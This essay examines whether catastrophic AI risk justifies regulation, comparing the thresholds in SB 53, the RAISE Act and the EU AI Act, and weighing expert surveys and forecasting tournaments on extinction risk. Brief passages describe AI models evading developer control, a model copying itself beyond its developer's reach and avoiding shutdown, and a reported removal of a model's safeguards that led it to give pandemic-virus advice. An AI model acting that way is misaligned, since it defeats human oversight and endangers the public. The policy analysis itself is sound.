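# Catastrophic AI Risk as a Ground for Regulation: Expert Surveys and the Case For and Against Acting Before Harm

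## The question: may governments regulate against a catastrophe that has not happened?

Several governments now regulate advanced artificial intelligence partly to prevent disasters that AI has not yet caused. California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also counts Illinois among the states with such laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes comparable duties. These laws deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which lawmakers often identify by the computing power used to train them.

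Much safety law was written after accidents, when investigators had studied a crashed aircraft or collapsed bridge and legislators wanted to prevent a repeat. Regulators trying to prevent a first AI catastrophe would have no such event to study, and the catastrophe might be so large or so permanent that rules written afterwards would protect nobody. A government therefore has to choose between waiting for proof that might come too late and acting on incomplete evidence, which could burden a useful technology unnecessarily.

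In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson imagines scientists telling a regulatory agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They cannot put a figure on the danger, but most researchers in the field think the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. Tokson argues that the lack of a figure alone should not stop the agency from acting. The real case is somewhat harder than the hypothetical. On Tokson's reading of a recent survey, a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more, but an expert could give such an estimate and still think disaster unlikely.

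### What the laws count as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or damage in the billions of dollars. There is no natural threshold at which large harm becomes catastrophic, so each law or survey has to set its own. Existential risk, the most extreme kind, is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

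California drew its line fairly low. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have behaved in one of the following ways:

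- It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

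New York has since adopted almost the same wording as California in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", which the National Law Review says meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had no separate category for a model that evades control. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley traces the change to an amendment. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also set a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Neither legislature explains in its findings why it chose 50.

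The EU Act has no such number. *Article 3* defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so widely or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The closest the Act comes to a measure of size is in its preamble, where *Recital 110* mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city or community. The same recital covers discrimination and disinformation, so systemic risk is much broader than catastrophic risk.

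| Law | Term | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | Critical harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| EU, AI Act | Systemic risk | "Significant impact"; no figure |

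The laws also differ in which models they cover. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under *Article 51* of the EU Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of that threshold.

The American definition specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable, since neither statute attaches a percentage to "foreseeable" or "material". It also differs greatly from existential risk. Fifty-one serious injuries with no deaths would be enough, and a single airliner crash can cause more harm than that. Yet the definition would not cover people gradually and permanently losing control of their institutions to AI systems if no single incident caused the loss.

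### How AI might cause such harm

Most of the concern falls under misuse, loss of control or concentration of power. Someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, or to attack the computer systems that hospitals and power grids depend on, with far less skill than this takes now. People might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down an AI system, which is how the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) describes loss of control. A small group might use AI to replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and so take power that nobody could later win back.

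Lawmakers have given the least attention to the last of these, concentration of power. The California findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists four risks that developers must always assess under the EU code: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code mentions concentration of power only among examples of other risks for developers to consider. The California and New York laws would not cover some forms of it, because they exclude lawful federal activity.

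### Rules before the harm, liability after it

Preventive regulation means rules that apply before the harm they target has occurred. Under SB 53, for instance, a large developer must publish its methods for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not any harm ever occurs. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model.

Under liability law, a court acts after an injury and orders whoever caused it to pay. The prospect of paying gives firms a reason to take care. This is attractive for ordinary accidents because no official has to guess in advance which precautions are worthwhile. The firm, which usually knows its product best, makes that judgment and pays if it is wrong.

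The threat of lawsuits gives a firm too little reason to take precautions when a disaster could do more damage than the firm can pay for. A precaution benefits society if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. But bankruptcy caps the firm's loss at the value of its assets, so a firm that worries only about lawsuits ignores any harm beyond that. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the firm has $50 billion in assets, and a $200 million precaution would lower the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the firm, so the firm has no financial reason to take it.

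Compulsory insurance would raise the cap on what victims could recover, but insurers' capital is also limited. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or collect damages.

This argument applies only to harm greater than the firm's assets. The richest AI companies could pay for a $1 billion incident, so fear of lawsuits would still deter them at the threshold set by California and New York. It would do less to deter a smaller company. SB 53 classes developers as large starting at $500 million in annual revenue, and a firm of that size might well not survive a $1 billion judgment. The case for preventive rules over liability therefore strengthens as the feared harm grows, and it is strongest for existential harm, where the evidence is most disputed.

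Governments can use both regulation and litigation. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want oversight during development as well as litigation. The RAISE Act takes the regulatory approach. According to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, from the insurance publisher IRMI, the state attorney general enforces the Act and private parties have no right to sue under it.

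### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech, and in these statutes, "risk" covers any chance of harm. Decision theorists use the word only for cases where both the possible outcomes and their odds are known. A casino faces this kind of risk at the roulette table, and a car insurer with decades of claims on file faces roughly the same kind. Under uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but do not know their odds, as with whether a new pandemic will begin in the next ten years. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, for example, had not thought of damage to the ozone layer as a possibility.

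AI catastrophe is mostly a case of uncertainty and partly one of ignorance. A biological attack aided by a model is easy to describe but hard to assign odds to. What future models will be able to do is less clear, because training produces abilities that nobody planned. Arbel and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which its developers trained to work with language but which turned out to play chess well. The EU Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but there are no past frequencies from which to calculate the probability of these events. Tokson concedes that the 10 percent figure is the best guess of published experts.

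The distinction determines how a regulator can reason. If the odds are known, a regulator can multiply the probability of a harm by its size to get the expected loss, then compare that with the cost of prevention. Without known odds, a regulator must either treat expert guesses as odds or adopt a rule that works without them, such as guarding against the worst plausible outcome. Neither method helps against a danger nobody has thought of. About the best a government can do there is keep watch, and the California findings defend incident reporting partly on the ground that it lets the state respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

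Uncertainty alone does not favour either side. Sceptics of regulation sometimes argue that dangers nobody can predict deserve little weight. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI's future benefits are just as uncertain. That seems right, but it only removes an objection to regulation and does not establish a positive case for it.

### The argument for acting early

That case can be set out in four premises.

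1. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible.
2. The harm could not be repaired afterwards.
3. Available measures would lower the probability.
4. The cost of those measures is proportionate to the danger they would remove.

If all four hold, governments may adopt the measures before any catastrophe has happened, but whether they must is a separate question.

Both premises have to be true of the same event. A cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage is fairly plausible, but societies recover from such losses, so the second premise is weak there. Extinction fully satisfies the second premise, but its probability is what people dispute most. A defender can easily combine the likelihood of the cyberattack with the finality of extinction without noticing, but that does not show that any one danger meets both conditions. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen is perhaps the best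 case for the argument, because it is more likely than extinction and much harder to undo than a cyberattack.

The case for acting before harm also assumes, without saying so, that a state may restrict people on the basis of a judgment many of them reject. According to Tokson, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argue that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much existing law. The reply has force, but it would not apply to a narrower principle that ruled out only burdensome restrictions based on speculative evidence.

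Narayanan and Kapoor also deny the first premise. Some people who deny it think the disaster scenarios are far-fetched. Others, including these two, argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to base policy on it, because nothing like it has happened before. Someone can hold this second view and still think the danger is real.

People who deny the second premise expect AI to cause harm gradually, in ways that people can see and correct, so that courts and legislatures can respond as they did to cars and chemicals. For many harms they are probably right. But the EU code lists two features that can contribute to a systemic risk: the harm can develop faster than anyone can counter it, and it can be permanent. A model that had copied itself onto computers outside its developer's reach might show both.

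Critics dispute the third premise for different reasons. Some think rules for a few large companies will miss the danger. Arbel and colleagues, who favour regulation, describe an experiment that supports this objection. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, though Arbel and colleagues add that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. If anyone with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards, duties on the original developer achieve less. California's legislators partly acknowledged this problem when they found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Some of the most alarmed observers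 also reject the third premise, at least for the present laws, because they think disclosure rules are too weak to prevent anything.

Those who deny the fourth premise mostly worry that regulation would sacrifice medical advances, economic growth, and even protection against other disasters. Another group fears that talk of future catastrophe will crowd out action on discrimination and other harms that AI does today. Arbel and colleagues answer the first group that regulation is not a ban, and the second that many of the same rules address both present and future harms, since officials who screen a system before release can look for either kind. Both answers work better for some measures than for others. Publishing a risk assessment would probably cost a company with half a billion dollars in revenue little. A licensing system or a halt to training would cost far more, so someone could consistently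 accept all four premises for risk assessments but reject the fourth for licensing or a halt.

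## What surveys of AI researchers have asked and found

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one, so people who think that probability is high enough to justify regulation rely heavily on expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' judgments. They most often cite surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In each survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

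Other surveys seem to contradict this, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the surveys asked and whom they asked. In 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3 percent named existential risk. In 2025, a panel of AI risk specialists gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe within five years from a single type of danger.

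### The AI Impacts surveys

All three surveys went to people who had recently published at leading venues for AI research. The 2016 survey covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 authors replied, a response rate of 21 percent. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences and drew 738 responses, a rate of 17 percent. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. That survey drew 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15 percent, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the two later surveys. The researchers offered each respondent $50 or the equivalent for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

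AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but appears not to have published the results, which its methods *FAQ* still described as "coming soon" in June 2026. The latest available figures are therefore three years old.

One question in all three surveys had respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

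Near the end of the 2023 survey, each person also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All of them asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the time limit:

- The general version gave "future AI advances" as the cause and set no time limit. Of 1,321 people who answered, 47 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance.
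- The loss-of-control version gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Of 661 people, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent.
- The hundred-year version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added. Of 655 people, 41 percent gave at least 10 percent.

The share of researchers who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording. Part of that range is to be expected, because a disaster is less likely to happen within a century than ever, so the question limited to a hundred years should get lower estimates than the general one.

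The loss-of-control version should have got lower answers too, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but it got higher ones. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves, and a gap of four points between groups of this size could be chance.

The 38 percent is harder to explain, because the same people answered that question and one of the extinction questions. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would arrive, both of which should push the answers up. The most likely explanation is that respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, so every point they gave to disaster left one fewer for the other outcomes. That would be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than by what it asks.

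Tokson's statement that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more is true only for the loss-of-control wording of the question. Under the other three wordings, a large minority gave an estimate that high.

That version also had a median of 10 percent, against 5 percent for the others. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few chose anything between 5 and 10 percent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once more than half answer 10 or higher. Here that share rose by only four percentage points, from 47 to 51 percent, so the doubled median is weak evidence that researchers thought loss of control twice as likely as extinction from any AI cause.

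On the general version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question at Harvard University. A few high answers can produce this gap. If five researchers answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent, the median would be 5 percent, but the 65 percent answer would raise the mean to 16.2 percent. The median is therefore better for describing a typical researcher. The mean depends heavily on how high the most worried minority's estimates are, so an advocate who quotes it without the median makes the field sound more alarmed than it is.

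Researchers did not grow more pessimistic between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI far more prominent, even though they came to expect powerful AI sooner. On the five-outcome question, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The year by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

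Grace and colleagues summarise two surveys by other teams, which provide some independent check. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes, and the 524 respondents gave the extremely bad one a median probability of 2 percent. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent agreed. The 5 percent median therefore does not hold across all surveys of the field, though a good many researchers in each of these surveys took the danger seriously.

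In 2023, 68 percent of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. About 70 percent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49 percent in 2016. But 55 percent also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

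AI researchers were split over the speed of progress. When AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower one and 39 percent a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the two surveys asked different questions, so their results do not measure a trend.

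### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons from the previous round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

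The study covered 24 types of risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show the damage they expected by September 2030. They did this both for a business-as-usual scenario with no additional AI safeguards and for one in which governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

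Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that become able to cause mass harm by gaining abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21 percent. Both estimates fell to 12 percent when experts assumed pragmatic measures, which is some evidence that available measures would lower the probability. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert could imagine a different set.

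These numbers look far more alarming than those from AI Impacts, especially as they cover only five years. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm as grave as the global collapse of democracy.

A million deaths is a far greater harm than $100 billion in damage, which a single severe hurricane can cause. In cost-benefit analyses, US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would count as a loss of over $10 trillion, more than 100 times the financial threshold.

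Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. This suggests that experts could add up losses from many incidents, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. If so, AI-assisted fraud costing slightly more than $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe after five years.

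Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. Each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk, covering all kinds of harm together, so readers cannot tell how much of the 21.5 percent reflects mass death and how much reflects financial loss. The study therefore supports the premise that large AI harms are fairly likely, but it does not show that those harms would be irreversible.

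The experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated by treating the risks as independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance, but these risks overlap. For example, an attack with an AI-designed pathogen could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

### What worries researchers most

The UCL team surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 percent thought the reverse. The team also asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty topics.

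Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of them. Malicious use came up most often, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and the impact on jobs at 7.1. Karanam concludes that researchers' concerns are much more immediate and varied than talk of extinction suggests.

That seems right, but 3.4 percent understates concern about catastrophe. Even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the answers, so any single topic would look small. The team counted worries about aligning and controlling AI (4 percent) and about human disempowerment (1 percent) as separate topics. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4 percent of answers, and probably somewhat less, because one answer could fall under several topics. Some of those who wrote "malicious use" may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics, but Karanam notes that few of them described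 specific cases, so nobody can say how many.

Even if the answers behind the 3 percent figure were sorted perfectly, that figure would be compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent, because "what worries you most?" and "how likely is it?" are different questions. People asked what worries them most have to choose one concern from many, and they may choose it because it is likely, already happening, or relevant to their own work. They can estimate how likely a particular outcome is even if they rarely think about it.

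A researcher who is sure that AI is spreading misinformation today, and who gives extinction a 5 percent chance at some unknown date, could honestly name misinformation as the bigger worry. Similarly, many homeowners would say that damp or the mortgage worries them most about their house, and hardly any would say fire. Yet the same people would put the chance of a fire above zero, and most of them pay for insurance against it.

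In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, a larger share than for any other development listed. Yet the same respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent to an outcome as bad as extinction. Seventy-three percent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. That finding may be more useful to regulators, since an engineered pandemic is perhaps the best case for acting early.

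The Delphi panel showed the same gap between worry and expected damage. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns, but only twentieth by expected severity. Part of that gap may be because all the experts chose top concerns, while only those who claimed relevant expertise in a risk rated its severity.

The UCL result is evidence against the claim that extinction is the main fear of people in the field, though researchers may still think it has a non-negligible chance of happening. The AI Impacts result does not show that they worry about it much.

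### Whether the wording inflates the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects that asking people for the probability of extinction already suggests that it is a serious possibility.

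AI Impacts replies that it varied the wording to test for this kind of problem, and that the median answer was 5 or 10 percent for every version. Half the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. These checks show that the result does not depend on one phrase, but they do not fully answer Dietterich's objection, because every version still mentioned extinction and asked for a percentage.

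There is evidence that asking for a percentage can greatly affect people's estimates of risk. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public to estimate existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage without seeing the examples.

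AI Impacts doubts that this happened to its respondents. A researcher who meant one in a million would presumably have typed 0 or 1, not 5, and the many who typed 10 or more are unlikely to have meant a tiny chance. Researchers who had thought more about the subject, and so had probably come across other improbable events, gave slightly higher figures. These points are reasonable, but they assume that respondents already had a definite figure in mind. Many may not have had one until they took the survey. Repeating the lightning experiment on AI researchers would be the obvious test.

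AI Impacts also concedes a problem with the wording of its extinction questions. They combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to everyone dying. AI Impacts suspects that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. The common claim that "researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction" therefore misquotes the survey. The error matters less for the argument about regulation, because permanent disempowerment would also be irreversible.

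### Who takes part

85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not respond. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

To limit selection bias, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered a $50 payment, which gave people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few could have quit in annoyance over the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. People in industry, women and highly cited authors were less likely to respond, but most such differences had little connection with how respondents assessed the outcome of advanced AI.

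The best evidence that the results don't just reflect the views of committed worriers comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. But the same finding makes the number less convincing as a forecast. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may be what researchers write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

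In 2023, 58 percent of the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. That is more than 1,500 researchers who had published at leading venues, too many to dismiss as a fringe even if everyone who ignored the survey was unconcerned. In that case, however, they would be only about 8 percent of those invited.

AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4 percent, so critics who prefer that survey cannot cite response rate as their reason. AI Impacts also says that the UCL team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys.

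Selection is a much bigger problem when organisers choose people for their interest in AI risk. The Delphi study required either two years' work in a relevant role or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and some of its experts nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than other AI experts. A survey in February 2026 drew on an even more selective group, 59 people around the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. Their median estimate of existential risk was 25 percent, five times that of the AI Impacts respondents. People who think a danger is large are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

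*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports even greater concern among attendees of a Harvard event. Before it began, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40 and 60 percent. The attendees had chosen to come to a discussion of the subject, and the question's wording differed slightly from the wording AI Impacts used.

The specialists could still be right. Climate scientists also worry more about climate change than geologists do, perhaps because they know more about it. To see whether something similar holds for AI, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from safety research. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate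 ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78 percent of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so reading and worry would be linked even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Reading more may still make some researchers worry more. Field's survey does give grounds for discounting confident dismissals by researchers who do not know the arguments they are dismissing, but it does not establish how much weight those arguments deserve.

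### Whether building AI helps in forecasting its effects

Someone can be very good at training AI models without having any special insight into how governments, companies and criminals will use them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in many fields have predicted poorly.

The researchers' forecasts varied with how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although the two questions are nearly the same, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The form of the answer made a similar difference. People who named the number of years until there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence arrived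 at 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed dates arrived at 34.

A change of wording can move a forecast by decades, so the 5 percent figure is not reliable enough to treat as a measurement. Answers to the extinction questions were more stable, but they could still be wrong. Forecasters with a proven record on short-term questions have also given much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI researchers have.

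AI Impacts argues, in part, that governments cannot avoid guessing about the future, since a decision to leave a technology alone also rests on a guess about what it will do. That is true, but governments must still decide whose guess to trust and whether any numerical forecast should guide policy.

The more persuasive reply is that the surveys show some people who work on AI worry about existential risk, and this holds even if every respondent is a poor forecaster. People have often assumed that nobody in the field worries about it, which would give the public good reason to feel reassured if it were true. A regulator can therefore cite the surveys as evidence that many informed people think the danger is real, but citing them as evidence of how large the danger is is much riskier.

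### Who pays for the surveys

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the AI Impacts research. Both also support work on reducing existential risk from AI, so a critic might suspect the organisers of wanting alarming results to please their funders.

AI Impacts answers that it has little need to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased. Readers have to take the first point largely on trust. Grace and colleagues provided better protection by registering their 2023 analysis in advance and publishing the anonymised data, so sceptics can rerun the numbers. Neither step protects against a slanted choice of questions, but that is Dietterich's objection, and it would apply whoever funded the survey.

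The highest estimates do not depend on funders of this kind either. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but according to Saeri and colleagues, the bank had no influence on the data or the conclusions.

| Survey | Population | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two AI conferences | Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5% |
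| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors from the same two conferences | Same five outcomes | Median 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 14%; 48% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 authors from six AI venues | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023, general version | 1,321 of the 2,778 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% gave at least 10% |
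| AI Impacts, 2023, loss-of-control version | 661 of the 2,778 | Chance that inability to control AI causes it | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023, hundred-year version | 655 of the 2,778 | Chance that AI causes it within 100 years | Median 5%; 41% gave at least 10% |
| UCL, 2024 (Karanam) | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
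| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Familiarity with safety concepts; whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 21% had heard of instrumental convergence; 78% agreed on concern |
| Delphi study, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | 272 specialists in AI risk | Chance of over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks under business as usual; 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
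| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | Size of existential risk | Median 25% |

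## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels add

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys faced no penalty for inaccurate guesses. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to get more careful answers by rewarding accuracy, requiring written reasons and having participants argue with one another before giving their final estimates.

### How organisers score a forecast

Once the outcome of a question is known, organisers usually calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 80 percent can expect a score of 0.16 by reporting that figure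 and 0.20 by reporting 100 percent.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. The name comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

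Human extinction is a very different kind of question from those in the intelligence tournaments, which used events that looked between 10 and 90 percent likely. Tetlock and colleagues, who ran the superforecasting programme, expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.01 percent both score almost exactly zero.

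### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Over four stages, participants refined their individual forecasts in teams, and each team wrote up its main arguments. The institute gave prizes for reasons that helped others forecast more accurately.

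In this tournament a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which would be about 800 million people. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
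| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

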